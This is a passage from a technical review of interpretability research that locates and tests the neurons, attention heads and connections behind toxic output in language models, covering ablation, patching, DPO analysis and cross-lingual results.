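The paper's text and table also disagree on the results for larger numbers of heads. The text reports that going from 18 to 72 heads in LLaMA-3-8B lowered toxicity on ParaDetox from 0.263 to 0.145, but those figures belong to the Implicit Hate dataset. In the table, toxicity on ParaDetox fell only from 0.386 to 0.323.

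More heads did not always help either. In Qwen-7B, toxicity on ParaDetox was 0.416 with 18 heads, 0.381 with 36 and 0.411 with 72. In Mistral-7B, going from 5 heads to 10 raised toxicity from 0.248 to 0.306. With 18 heads it fell to 0.046, but perplexity rose from about 9 to 72, so the model had probably stopped writing sensible text.

#### What happened when they removed the heads

Shifting a head can lower toxicity even if the head did little to cause it, so removing heads is a better test. Wang and colleagues also removed heads, again using LLaMA-3-8B and the ToxiGen sentences. The table gives toxicity scores, with perplexity in brackets.

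| Heads removed | Ranked by PNS | Ranked by probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 (13.0) | 0.250 (13.0) |
| 6 | 0.233 (12.9) | 0.244 (19.0) |
| 12 | 0.225 (14.0) | 0.258 (17.9) |
| 24 | 0.218 (15.4) | 0.237 (16.2) |
| 36 | 0.209 (16.1) | 0.239 (30.5) |

The best evidence for the PNS ranking is that toxicity fell steadily as more of the heads it picked were removed, while removing the heads with the most accurate probes did more damage and had no consistent effect on toxicity. A head can evidently be very informative about toxicity without being a good target.

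However, the model kept 84% of its toxicity after losing all 36 heads, so they contribute to it, but most of the toxic text doesn't depend on them. Perplexity also rose by 24%, and the experiment didn't test the effect of removing random heads, so general damage could explain some of the reduction. The paper describes its heads as necessary and sufficient, but it reports no test of sufficiency, such as activating them after a harmless prompt to see whether the model becomes toxic.

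### Reading a head's output as words

Researchers can also project a head's output onto the vocabulary, as they can with a neuron's value vector. The logit lens does this without training but is often unreliable, so *Attention Lens* (Sakarvadia, Khan and colleagues, 2023) trained a separate decoder for each head. *Mind Your Manners*, a short student paper by Pettyjohn, turned this approach into DART (Degenerate Attention Response Tracking), a search for toxic heads.

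DART has three steps:

1. Run the model on a set of prompts and record each head's output.
2. Decode each output into the 50 words that it promotes most.
3. Count how many of those words are in a dictionary of toxic words, and rank the heads by their counts.

Pettyjohn applied it to GPT-2 small with 500 toxic and 500 non-toxic prompts. The decoders for the model's 144 heads had about 5.5 billion parameters, more than 40 times as many as the model. Pettyjohn combined the toxic words from the most toxic head into a single vector and subtracted it from that head's output. This reduced toxicity by about 29% and raised perplexity by 5%. The model collapsed when Pettyjohn built the vector from the whole toxic dictionary instead, so the decoded words were useful for choosing what to subtract.

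#### From 8 to 70 billion parameters

In August 2026, Pettyjohn and colleagues applied DART to much larger models in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, using decoders that need less compute. They decoded each head's output at the last token of 200 toxic prompts. To test the ranking, they removed the 15 highest-ranked heads and, separately, 15 random ones.

| | LLaMA-3-8B | LLaMA-3.3-70B |
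|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 1,024 | 5,120 |
| Toxic words counted, all heads | 9,395 | 29,699 |
| Share from the top head | 12.4% | 3.2% |
| Share from the top five heads | 35% | 10% |
| Change in toxicity, top 15 removed | −16.7% | −4.1% |
| Change in toxicity, 15 random heads removed | +4.2% | −0.5% |

In the 8B model, a few heads in the later layers stood out, and removing the top 15 reduced toxicity with little effect on perplexity. In the 70B model, the signal was spread over many more heads. Removing the flagged heads was not clearly better than removing random ones, since the difference was only 3.6 percentage points on 40 prompts.

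The paper attributes the failure at 70B to the more diffuse signal, but the strongest heads in the two models were about equally toxic. The top head in the 8B model produced 12.4% of 9,395 toxic words, or about 5.8 per prompt, and the top head in the 70B model produced about 4.8 per prompt. The 70B head's share is much smaller mainly because the larger model has many more heads that each add a few toxic words.

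The removal test was also less demanding for the 8B model, because fifteen heads are 1.5% of its total but only 0.3% of the 70B model's. A comparable test at 70B would remove about 75 heads. The experiment therefore shows that a short list of heads isn't enough at that size, but a longer one might be.

#### How much depends on the decoder

The 8B result is less certain than it looks because it depends on the decoder. Pettyjohn and colleagues tried four decoders on this model, and the same head ranked first with all of them. But the share of toxic words from the top five heads ranged from 16% to 35%. With the decoder that gave 35%, the later half of the layers had 167 times as many toxic words as the earlier half. With the other three, it had only about twice as many.

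The lists of 15 heads also had very different effects. Removing the heads listed by the recommended decoder lowered toxicity by 16.7%, and removing those listed by the logit lens lowered it by 7.3%. Removing those listed by either of the other two trained decoders changed it by less than 1%. Each result comes from a single run, and the paper warns that differences of a few percentage points are within the noise. Of the heads listed, only the top one is a dependable finding.

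*Head Pursuit* analyzes a head's outputs over many prompts together, rather than counting words after each prompt. It looks for a small set of toxic words whose stored vectors, added together in varying amounts, best reproduce those outputs. It selects one word at a time, about 50 in all, and refits the amounts after each selection. It then ranks heads by how much of the variation in their outputs the selected words explain.

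Flipping the sign of the top 8 heads in Mistral-7B reduced toxic continuations on RealToxicityPrompts by 17%, and flipping the top 32 reduced them by 34%. With heads chosen by the logit lens, the reductions were 9% and 29%. Choosing heads by looking at many prompts together therefore seems to help, though the advantage at 32 heads is small.

#### Visible toxicity and effective targets

DART's dictionary can find only explicit toxicity. It would also miss a head whose output doesn't resemble any toxic word but gives a later MLP block the information needed to promote one.

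When the August 2026 study extended the analysis beyond heads, it found signs of a mismatch between how visible toxicity is in an activation and how much subtracting it helps. In the 8B model, the outputs of MLP blocks contained the least visible toxicity of the six kinds of activation examined. Yet subtracting a toxic direction from them reduced toxicity by 34%, about three times as much as the original method of changing only the heads. The inputs to MLP blocks contained a lot of visible toxicity, but subtracting the direction there made the model more toxic.

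The paper reports a correlation of −0.43 between how visible toxicity was and how well the intervention worked, but with only six kinds of activation, a correlation that size could easily arise by chance. The large effect at the MLP outputs is more informative and agrees with Lee and colleagues' finding that MLP blocks produce the largest increases in a swearword's probability.

### Cutting connections instead of components

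If heads matter partly because of what they pass to later components, it makes sense to search for the connections themselves. Removing a head stops all of its effects, while cutting one connection only stops it from sending its output to one component. A head that supplies both an insult and the correct grammar could then still supply the grammar.

In 2023, three Harvard researchers tried this on GPT-2 small. Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023), in *Circuit Breaking*, treated the model as a graph with 158 nodes, consisting of the input, the output, 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks. Because components add their outputs to the residual stream, each one receives a sum:

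input to B = token's starting vector + outputs of all earlier components

Each term in this sum is a connection to B, and the whole model has 11,611 connections. To cut the connection from A to B, the researcher replaces A's term in B's input with zero or with A's average output.

#### Learning which connections to cut

Trying every combination would be impossible, so Li, Davies and Nadeau gave each connection an adjustable weight w between 0 and 1. Component B then receives

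w × (A's actual output) + (1 − w) × (replacement value)

All weights start at 1, which leaves the model unchanged. Training adjusts them to minimise

loss on ordinary text − α × loss on toxic text + penalty for cuts

The first term keeps the model good at predicting ordinary text, and the second makes it worse at predicting toxic text. The penalty grows during training, so the search first finds effective cuts and then favors using fewer. At the end, the method cuts every connection with a weight below a threshold and fully restores the others.

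The ordinary text consisted of 10,000 samples from OpenWebText. The toxic text came from the Politically Incorrect board of the forum 4chan and included only comments that Perspective API scored above 0.9.

#### The effect of 12 cuts

The search cut 12 connections, about 0.1% of the total, when it used zero as the replacement value, and 84 when it used average outputs. The table compares both versions with ordinary fine-tuning under similar conditions. The toxicity scores come from Detoxify, and a higher loss means worse predictions.

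| GPT-2 small | Toxicity after toxic prompts | Toxicity after the worst prompts | Loss on ordinary text | Loss on toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.453 | 0.944 | 4.264 | 4.954 |
| 12 connections cut | 0.328 | 0.567 | 4.280 | 5.027 |
| 84 connections cut | 0.280 | 0.441 | 4.180 | 4.895 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.009 | 0.008 | 4.240 | 11.817 |

(The paper's text gives the first baseline as 0.458.)

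Cutting twelve connections lowered toxicity by 28% and hardly affected ordinary text. The larger drop on the worst prompts is harder to interpret, because these were the prompts on which the unmodified model had scored above 0.9. If the model sampled its words at random, some of that drop would have happened on a second run without any cuts.

Fine-tuning almost eliminated toxicity, but it also damaged the model's response to toxic prompts. It raised the model's loss on ordinary text following a toxic passage from 4.617 to 7.402, while cutting 12 connections raised it only to 4.623. Cutting the connections was therefore a much narrower change, but it left most of the toxicity in place.

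The search was supposed to make the model worse at predicting toxic text, but the 12 cuts barely did so, and with 84 cuts the model predicted it slightly better. The model still wrote less toxic text. The cuts may have affected which words it generated without changing its general ability to predict how toxic comments continue. The paper doesn't report a comparison with 12 random cuts, so it is hard to tell how specific the chosen cuts were to toxicity.

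#### Paths and cuts

Li, Davies and Nadeau contrast their method with earlier searches for circuits, which are groups of connected components that carry out a task. Those searches look for connections that are sufficient for a behaviour, so the model still shows it when everything else is disabled. Their method looks for necessary connections, without which the behaviour stops.

The difference is like that between finding a road between two towns and finding which bridges to close to stop all traffic between them. If there are three separate roads, any one of them is sufficient for the trip, but closing one bridge won't stop the traffic. GPT-2 small still had a toxicity score of 0.328 after 12 cuts, so it clearly had other ways to produce toxic text. The two searches also cut very different numbers of connections for a similar effect, so neither list is likely to be the only possible one.

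#### Faster searches

Researchers have since developed quicker ways to score connections. Testing each one separately by activation patching would take 11,611 runs of GPT-2 small for every prompt. *Edge attribution patching* estimates all the effects together with two runs forward through the model and one backward, as *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) explains. For a connection from A to B, the estimate is

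effect ≈ (A's output in the other run − A's output in this run) · g

where g is the gradient, which measures how much the result would change with a tiny change in what B receives from A. For toxicity, the result could be the log probability of a chosen swearword, and the two runs could use a toxic prompt and a harmless one.

The estimate assumes that the effect of a change is proportional to its size. Suppose a swearword already has a probability of 99%. Slightly reducing a head's output might make almost no difference, while replacing the output completely might make the word unlikely. The gradient would then make an important connection look irrelevant. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes a later version that reduces this problem by averaging the gradient at several points between the two inputs.

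These methods are easiest when the two prompts have the same number of tokens, because the researcher has to match activations position by position. Pairs like those in ParaDetox usually differ in length, so it is simpler to write prompts that differ in a single word. The researcher can then use the estimates to choose a few dozen promising connections and actually cut them.

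## Testing whether the located components cause the toxicity

Each search produces a list of candidate neurons, heads, layers or connections. To find out whether they cause toxic text, a researcher has to change them and see what the model writes. But the toxicity score can fall for reasons that have little to do with the candidates.

### An intervention protocol

A good test has five parts.

1. Change the candidates. The researcher ablates all of them together, runs the model on prompts that played no part in the search, and compares the toxicity score with a new baseline.
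2. Change equally many random components. A single random set may be unusually important or unimportant, so the researcher should draw many sets, say 99.
3. Change components that match the candidates in layer and activation size, again with 99 sets.
4. Measure the damage. This takes perplexity on ordinary text and a score on some unrelated task, such as trivia questions.
5. Read the output. Someone should read a sample from each version without knowing which is which.

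The matched sets are needed because random neurons are too weak a control. In GPT-2 medium, Yang and colleagues found that more than 87% of neurons have a negative average activation, which in this model means they are nearly idle most of the time. A random set of 50 would contain about 44 of these neurons, and zeroing an idle neuron has almost no effect. A better control set matches each candidate with a neuron from the same layer that usually adds a vector of similar length to the residual stream.

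Another control keeps the place and size of the change but randomises its direction. If zeroing the candidates in a layer removes a vector of length 5 from the residual stream, the researcher subtracts a random vector of length 5 there instead. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) applies the same idea to an image model to estimate how much of an ablation's effect any change of that size would produce.

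The invented results below are for 50 candidate neurons.

| Neurons zeroed | Toxicity score | Perplexity | Trivia accuracy | Incoherent continuations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 22.0 | 20% | 1% |
| 50 candidates | 0.36 | 22.6 | 19% | 2% |
| 50 random (average of 99 sets) | 0.46 | 22.1 | 20% | 1% |
| 50 matched (average of 99 sets) | 0.43 | 22.7 | 19% | 2% |

Zeroing the candidates lowers toxicity by 0.10, but zeroing matched neurons lowers it by 0.03, so only 0.07 of that drop is specific to the candidates. If zeroing the candidates also has a larger effect than zeroing any of the 99 matched sets, chance is an unlikely explanation, because a set no different from the others would rank first out of 100 only 1% of the time.

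The last column matters because classifiers usually give gibberish a low score. Suppose an ablation turns 30% of the continuations into gibberish that scores 0.05 and leaves the rest unchanged, with an average score of 0.50. The overall average falls from 0.50 to 0.365, a 27% reduction, even though the coherent text is no less toxic.

A toxicity score can also miss small effects, because weakening one component may not change which word the model picks. On prompts with a known swearword, the researcher can instead measure the gap between the swearword's score and a harmless alternative's, before the model converts the scores into probabilities. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching*, this gap is usually more informative than a probability. Adding 2 to a word's score can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its starting probability. But the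 gap can also shrink because the model is damaged and all words are becoming equally likely. To detect this, the researcher can check both scores separately.

Zhang and Nanda (2023) found in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* that the choice of metric and the method of corrupting the prompt could change which components activation patching identified.

### Zeroing, averaging, damping and patching

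Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, describe two ways that replacing a component's activation can harm the model, deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of the information the component carried, and only this harm shows how much the model needs the component. Spoofing happens when the replacement value gives later layers wrong information, either because it resembles the activation for some other input or because it conflicts with the information from other components.

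To limit spoofing, Li and Janson replaced each component's activation with the constant that changed the model's predictions least. They tested this on GPT-2 small with sentences in which the model must name the right person, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". For the median component, this constant did 11% as much harm as zeroing, 33% as much as inserting the component's average activation, and 18% as much as inserting its activation on a random other sentence. Most of the apparent importance of a typical component therefore came from spoofing.

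#### Zeroing

Zeroing is the simplest method and needs no second prompt. It is fairly safe for a single neuron in GPT-2, since an inactive neuron's output is already close to zero. It is riskier for an attention head or a whole layer, whose output may never be near zero in normal use. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for studying reward models, warns that zeroing gives later layers inputs unlike those in training. It suggests zeroing when no contrasting pair of texts is available.

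#### Replacing with an average

An average activation is usually a more natural replacement value than zero, but it should come from the neutral controls. Suppose a neuron's activation averages 1.5 on the eliciting set and 0.1 on the neutral controls. If the researcher replaces its activation with 1.5, the neuron keeps promoting the same toxic words, and the ablation seems to show that it is irrelevant.

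Li and Janson's method has the same weakness if the researcher fits the constant on toxic prompts. The value that best preserves the model's predictions on those prompts may also keep the model toxic. Fitting the constant on ordinary text avoids this.

#### Damping

Damping a component disturbs the model less than zeroing it. The researcher can also try several damping factors to see whether toxicity falls steadily as the component gets weaker. A steady fall is better evidence that the component causes the toxicity than a drop at one setting, which could be an accident of that setting.

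A weak effect is hard to interpret. If halving a neuron's activation leaves the toxicity score unchanged, the neuron may be irrelevant, or the remaining activation may be enough to keep a swearword as the most likely next token.

#### Patching

Patching inserts a real activation, so it is less likely to produce a value the model never encounters. It can also be precise, because it tests only what differs between the two runs. If both prompts are hostile and only one contains an insult, patching can find components that process the insult, but it will miss those that respond to hostility in general. If the prompts also differ in topic, it will also find components that respond to the topic.

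Patching can also attribute to one component an effect that originated in another. A late component's activation depends on what earlier layers computed from the toxic prompt, so inserting it into a run on a harmless prompt may produce an insult even if the component only passed on a signal from an earlier neuron.

### How much of DPO's effect the toxic neurons explain

Patching activations between two versions of a model avoids differences in topic because both versions read the same prompt. Yang and colleagues used this method to test Lee and colleagues' claim that preference training (DPO) works by making toxic neurons less active. They took the 256 neurons whose value vectors were most similar to their toxicity probe, set them to their post-DPO activations, and left the rest of the model unchanged. If the claim were right, this change alone should have reproduced most of DPO's effect.

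They measured the share of the effect as

share = (original score − score after patching) / (original score − score after DPO)

In GPT-2 medium, patching the neurons lowered the Detoxify score on the challenge subset from 0.545 to 0.465, and DPO lowered it to 0.210. Patching therefore achieved 24% of DPO's reduction (0.080 / 0.335). The table gives the scores for all four models, with shares of DPO's effect in brackets.

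| | GPT-2 medium | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| After DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |
| 256 toxic neurons patched | 0.465 (24%) | 0.488 (3.1%) | 0.482 (2.5%) | 0.455 (16.5%) |
| Four neuron groups patched | 0.139 (121%) | 0.278 (85%) | 0.260 (94%) | 0.138 (117%) |

The shares for Llama and Gemma are too small to distinguish confidently from zero. A drop of 0.006 over 1,199 prompts is equivalent to seven continuations changing in score from 1 to 0. Mistral's share is also slightly uncertain, because another table in the paper lists the model's score after DPO as 0.221, which would raise the share to 18%.

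Yang and colleagues write that toxic neurons make up less than 0.05% of all neurons and account for 2.5% to 24% of the reduction. The first figure is wrong for GPT-2 medium, where 256 of 98,304 neurons is 0.26%, and even the shorter list of 59 neurons with a toxic word in their top ten is 0.06%. For the three larger models, the shorter lists are well below 0.05%, but the 256 neurons are not, and the 2.5% to 24% range is for the 256 neurons. The mistake doesn't affect the main conclusion, since 0.26% is still a tiny fraction.

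#### What the share does and doesn't measure

The 24% is a share of DPO's effect, not of the model's toxicity. The patch removed 15% of GPT-2 medium's toxicity score, close to the result of Duan and colleagues, who removed less than 17% by suppressing toxic neurons in the same model. Ablating these neurons could have a larger effect, because DPO made them less active without switching them off.

The paper's tables don't include the protocol's control sets, in which 256 random or matched neurons would be given their post-DPO activations, so part of the 24% might not be specific to toxic neurons. Yang and colleagues also computed the averages they inserted from the same 1,199 prompts on which they measured toxicity.

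One experiment is described as setting each neuron to its average activation after DPO. Taken literally, this holds the neuron at one value, so it also removes any brief spike in activation before an insult. Setting the same neurons to their average from before DPO would show how much of the drop in toxicity comes from holding them constant and how much from the lower activation.

#### The four groups

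To find the rest of the effect, Yang and colleagues looked at every neuron whose contribution along the toxic direction fell during DPO. They sorted these neurons into four groups by whether the value vector points towards or away from the toxic direction, and whether the activation before DPO was positive or negative.

- Value vector towards the toxic direction, positive activation. The neuron promotes toxicity, and DPO makes it less active. Lee and colleagues considered only this group.
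- Value vector towards the toxic direction, negative activation. The neuron works weakly against toxicity, and DPO makes the activation more negative.
- Value vector away from the toxic direction, positive activation. The neuron works against toxicity, and DPO makes it more active.
- Value vector away from the toxic direction, negative activation. The neuron weakly promotes toxicity, and DPO moves the activation upwards.

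Patching all four groups together reduced toxicity more than DPO did in GPT-2 medium and Mistral, and almost as much in Llama and Gemma. In GPT-2 medium, patching only the first group, about 4,000 neurons, lowered the toxicity score to 0.407. Adding the last group, about 29,000 neurons with tiny contributions, lowered it to 0.216, nearly the same as DPO.

This is good evidence that many small changes add up to most of DPO's effect. But the four groups contain more than half of the neurons in each model, and Yang and colleagues selected them because DPO had moved them in the right direction. They left out the neurons that DPO had moved the other way, so it isn't surprising that the patch sometimes beat DPO. When they patched only the neurons they had left out, toxicity rose in all four models. In GPT-2 medium it reached 0.853, though perplexity also rose from about 22 to about 420, so much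 of that text was probably incoherent.

Patching the four groups left GPT-2 medium's perplexity unchanged, but the overlap between its output and real Wikipedia text fell from 0.193 to 0.170, which suggests damage that was not reflected in perplexity. The unchanged perplexity would also be surprising if patching fixed more than half of the model's neurons at constant values. Yang and colleagues may in practice have shifted the activations by the average change, which would let the neurons keep responding to the prompt.

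They also reduced toxicity without using any activations from the model after DPO. They changed the activations of 55% of neurons by 1% in the direction that should reduce toxicity according to the probe. GPT-2 medium's toxicity score fell to 0.203 and Mistral's to 0.125. Equally small changes in random directions would be a useful control, because with greedy decoding a slight change in one token can lead to a different continuation.

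Even so, the 256 neurons in GPT-2 medium had about 44 times as much effect per neuron as the four groups. Toxicity in this model seems to depend partly on a small set of unusually influential neurons and partly on a much larger number that matter only in combination.

### Why amplifying works when removing doesn't

Lee and colleagues restored the toxicity of their DPO model by making seven neurons far more sensitive, but suppressing the toxic neurons in the original model reduces toxicity only a little. Both results can be true because many components write to the residual stream in similar directions and others write in opposing directions.

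Suppose a model chooses between an insult and a harmless word. Forty components each add 0.2 to the insult's lead, for a total of 8, and other components subtract 5. The insult leads by 3 and has a probability of 95%. Removing one of the forty reduces the lead to 2.8 and the probability to 94%, so the model still writes the insult.

On a milder prompt, the opposing components subtract 9, and the insult trails by 1 with a probability of 27%. Multiplying one component's contribution by ten adds 1.8, which raises the probability to 69%. Removing that component instead lowers the probability only from 27% to 23%. Removal can take away only what the component was contributing, but amplification has no such limit. An amplification experiment therefore shows what a component could do and may greatly exaggerate its normal effect.

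If a researcher ablates components that promote the insult together with components that oppose it, the effects may cancel, and the group will look irrelevant. Ablating only the opposing components would make the model more toxic.

#### Backup components

The example assumes that removing one component leaves the others' outputs unchanged, but those outputs may change. Researchers have found backup attention heads that become active only when another head fails. *How to use and interpret activation patching* cites an estimate that such backups replaced about 70% of the lost contribution in one study. With that much compensation, removing a component that normally adds 1 to an insult's lead would reduce the lead by only 0.3.

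Ablating components together can reveal whether they compensate for each other. Suppose that ablating head A or head B alone lowers the toxicity score by 0.01, but ablating both lowers it by 0.12. Either head can largely compensate for the loss of the other, but the model needs at least one of them to produce that toxicity. Testing every pair of GPT-2 medium's 384 heads would take 73,536 runs over the prompt set, so a researcher would normally test only pairs of strong candidates, or ablate candidates cumulatively and watch for a sudden drop in the score.

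Redundancy is also one possible reason why removing 15 flagged heads from a 70-billion-parameter model did little more than removing random ones.

#### When patching and ablation disagree

Patching in one component can be enough to produce an insult even when ablating any single component doesn't prevent it. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that this can happen even in a very simple model, because patching depends on how much a component's contribution differs between two runs, while ablation depends on its contribution within one run.

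For example, suppose two components each subtract 0.5 from an insult's lead on a harmless prompt, so the insult trails by 1. On a toxic prompt, each adds 1 instead. Patching one component's toxic activation into the harmless run changes its contribution from −0.5 to 1, which puts the insult ahead by 0.5 and suggests that the component is decisive. Zeroing either component in the harmless run still leaves the insult trailing by 0.5, so an ablation test would suggest that the same component is dispensable.

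### Successful edits are weak evidence of location

Research on how language models store facts has undermined the inference that if changing the weights in a layer removes a behaviour, the behaviour was located in that layer.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) ran causal tracing on 652 facts that GPT-J could reproduce. They then replaced each fact with a false one using ROME, a method that rewrites a fact in a single MLP layer, and repeated this at nine layers. The correlation between tracing effect and editing success was close to zero in most layers and slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, although editing should have worked best where tracing found the largest effect.

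The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. These figures are less striking than they look, because ROME achieved more than 96% of the maximum possible improvement, on average, at every layer except the last, leaving little variation for tracing to predict.

The results with other editing methods and goals are more convincing because the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average in those experiments, yet tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. The experiment closest to removing toxicity tried to erase a fact by making the correct answer less likely.

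Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that the model accumulates in others. Causal tracing measures where information passes during normal use, while editing measures where new information can override it. This would explain why Das and colleagues could reduce toxicity in GPT-2 XL by editing random layers. However, Hase and colleagues' evidence comes from two models and short factual prompts, and it may not extend to toxicity, because a fact has one right answer but a prompt can be continued with many different insults.

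#### Random heads that work as well as located ones

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) showed for truthfulness that comparing the located components with random ones may not solve the problem. Wang and Veitch used probe accuracy to choose 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in the model Alpaca-7B. Shifting the outputs of these heads along a truthful direction made the model's answers more truthful and informative than doing the same to 16 random heads. They repeated the random choice 16 times, and the difference was far too large to be due to chance.

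Wang and Veitch then replaced the simple shift with the best edit they could find, a small change to the heads' outputs trained on pairs of true and false answers. Editing the 16 located heads this way worked about as well as training the output weights of every attention layer, but editing the random heads often worked just as well. They also edited 24 heads one at a time, and five matched the fully trained model, though none of the five had an especially accurate probe.

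The first comparison favoured the located heads because the researchers used the same activations to rank the heads and to calculate the shifts. A head with an inaccurate probe gets a noisy shift, which may fail even if the head would be a good place to intervene. The comparisons in *CausalDetox* that shift located and random heads have the same weakness, since those shifts also come from activations on toxic and non-toxic text.

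This objection applies less to ablation, because zeroing a head mainly removes what the head was already contributing. A modest effect from ablation is therefore better evidence of where toxicity originates than a large effect from a trained edit.

### What counts as evidence

Barez and colleagues, in their 2026 survey, recommend testing whether components are necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour. For a toxicity score, their measure of necessity is

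necessity = 1 − (score after ablation / original score)

This gives only 0.16 for Wang and colleagues' 36 heads and 0.28 for Li, Davies and Nadeau's 12 connections. Even the better-understood circuits that Barez and colleagues surveyed typically explain only 60% to 80% of the variation in a behaviour.

One way to measure sufficiency is to replace the activations of everything outside the chosen set and check how much of the behaviour remains. This suits a narrow task with a single correct word. It would be a poor test of 256 toxic neurons, because a model couldn't write a sentence with nothing else working normally. Patching the neurons' activations from a toxic run into a harmless one is a fairer test.

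Specificity is the effect on the target behaviour divided by the total effect on all the behaviours tested. If an ablation changes the toxicity score by 0.08, the share of angry but acceptable replies by 0.05 and trivia accuracy by 0.03, the specificity is 0.08 / 0.16, or 0.5. This ratio depends heavily on which other behaviours the researcher includes, so the separate effects are more informative.

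Barez and colleagues call localisation a useful starting point but say it doesn't explain how a model computes something. A component with a strong causal effect may be only a small part of the mechanism.

#### When a partial answer is enough

An incomplete list of components can still be useful. A developer who wants less toxic output needs an intervention that works and does little damage, even if other components would have served equally well. In GPT-2 medium, the 256 toxic neurons are also a sensible place to start looking for the rest of the mechanism, because each has a much larger effect than the average neuron.

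A list of components that is good enough for reducing toxicity might still be unsafe to use for detecting it. If a developer monitors 256 neurons for signs of toxic output, the model can still produce insults through other components without being detected. Wang and Veitch make the same point about truthfulness, arguing that monitoring a few heads would require evidence that the location is unique or at least necessary.

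The table lists the test needed to support each claim about a component. The last three tests also need the checks for damage and incoherent text.

| Claim | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| It responds to toxic text | Compare its activations on new matched pairs of toxic and non-toxic texts | A consistent difference within pairs |
| It promotes toxic words | Project its output onto the vocabulary just before the model writes a toxic word | A higher score for toxic words, taking the sign of the activation into account |
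| It contributes to toxic output | Ablate it on held-out prompts | A larger fall in toxicity than from ablating matched components |
| It is necessary | Ablate it alone on held-out prompts | Toxicity falls close to its level on neutral controls; if this takes several ablations at once, only the group is necessary |
| It is sufficient | Patch its activation from a toxic run into harmless runs | Toxic output appears, and more often than after patching matched components |

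## Checking the result with other prompts, classifiers, languages and models

Held-out prompts from the same benchmark can confirm that a list of components works, but they share the benchmark's topics and phrasing. A stricter check is to repeat the whole search under different conditions and see whether it finds the same components.

### Comparing two lists

Suppose a researcher splits the eliciting set for GPT-2 medium into halves, runs the same search on each, and keeps the top 100 neurons from both. The two lists have 40 neurons in common. If the searches had picked neurons at random, the expected number would be

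100 × 100 / 98,304 ≈ 0.10

so chance can't explain the overlap. Some papers would report it as 40%, the share of each list that is also on the other. Others would report the Jaccard index, which divides the 40 shared neurons by the 160 that appear on either list and gives 0.25.

Random lists are a weak baseline, though, because most searches give higher ranks to neurons that are active on English text. If only 5,000 neurons are active enough to rank highly, random lists drawn from those would share two. Running the search again on neutral controls is more informative. If 30 of the 40 shared neurons also appear in the new list, those 30 probably have little to do with toxicity.

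Even an overlap that is specific to toxicity has two possible explanations. The model might have 40 neurons that always rank near the top, with noise filling the other 60 places. Or it might have 250 equally good candidates, of which each search finds a random 100, so that two lists would also share about 40 (100 × 100 / 250). A third set of prompts can distinguish between them. If each pair of lists still shares 40 neurons, about 40 should appear on all three lists under the first explanation, but only about 16 (250 × 0.4³) under the second.

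Correlating the ranks of all components is less useful. For the 70-billion-parameter model in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, the logit lens and a trained decoder gave the same five attention heads as the most toxic, but the rank correlation over all 5,120 heads was 0.02. The correlation is dominated by the many heads that promote hardly any toxic words, and the order of those heads is close to arbitrary.

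The researcher should also test each list by ablating its neurons on the prompts from the other half. Two lists with few neurons in common may reduce toxicity equally well if the model has many interchangeable components.

### Changing the classifier

To test the classifier's influence, the researcher labels the same texts with a second classifier and repeats the search. The overlap between lists from two halves of the texts, both labeled by the same classifier, is the most overlap to expect between classifiers. Suppose the lists from two halves share 40 neurons under Detoxify's labels. If a list from Detoxify shares 35 with a list from a hate speech classifier, the choice of classifier hardly matters. If they share only 10, most of the list depends on what the classifier counts as toxic. The lists from the two classifiers should also come from different halves, because using the same texts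 would inflate the overlap.

No published study appears to have done this for toxic neurons. Beniwal and Singh used two classifiers, but they used them to score the output of their altered models.

### Prompt sets in other languages

*PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024) extends the method beyond English with 425,000 prompts in 17 languages, taken from web text and partly translated by machine. With this many prompts, it is easy to select separate sets that elicit toxic text in each language and keep others for testing.

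The other, *RTP-LX* by de Wynter, Watts and colleagues, is much smaller but more carefully made. It starts from 1,000 RealToxicityPrompts prompts, which professional translators adapted to 27 other languages, replacing American references where they could. In Haitian French, for example, George Washington might become Toussaint Louverture. For most languages, it also adds 50 to 100 prompts without profanity that were hard to translate and could lead to something offensive to a native speaker. For instance, a harmless-looking question about the role of a monarch is sensitive in Thailand.

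Translation can change which prompts qualify as non-toxic. *Aya Model* (2024) translated non-toxic English prompts and found that about 5% more of them scored as toxic in German, Hindi, Korean and Portuguese than in ten other languages. The translations may have been harsher, or the classifier may have been stricter in those languages. Either way, a researcher who used the same cut-off for every language would get eliciting sets that differ in more than language.

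*Breaking mBad! Supervised Fine-tuning for Cross-Lingual Detoxification* (2025) describes a multilingual version of ParaDetox that can supply contrast sets. It pairs toxic sentences with matching neutral ones in seven languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Chinese.

### Toxic neurons shared between languages

The main study of this question is by Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*. They had found that preference training on English pairs alone made multilingual models less toxic in 17 languages. In mGPT, which has 1.3 billion parameters, the toxicity probability fell from 46.8% to 3.9%. To explain this, they looked for toxic neurons in mGPT with Lee and colleagues' method:

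1. They trained a probe on English Jigsaw comments and kept the 100 value vectors, out of 196,608, that were most similar to it.
2. They ran the model on English prompts from RTP-LX and kept the 36 neurons whose average activation over the next 20 tokens was above zero.
3. They lowered the activations of these 36 neurons by a fixed amount and measured toxicity in all 17 languages.

The average toxicity score fell from 0.175 to 0.032. Some value vectors promote related words in several languages at once, such as sexual terms in English, Spanish, Russian and Italian. Raising the activations of four neurons made the model complete "I want to" and its translations as obscene sentences in English, Chinese, French and Spanish.

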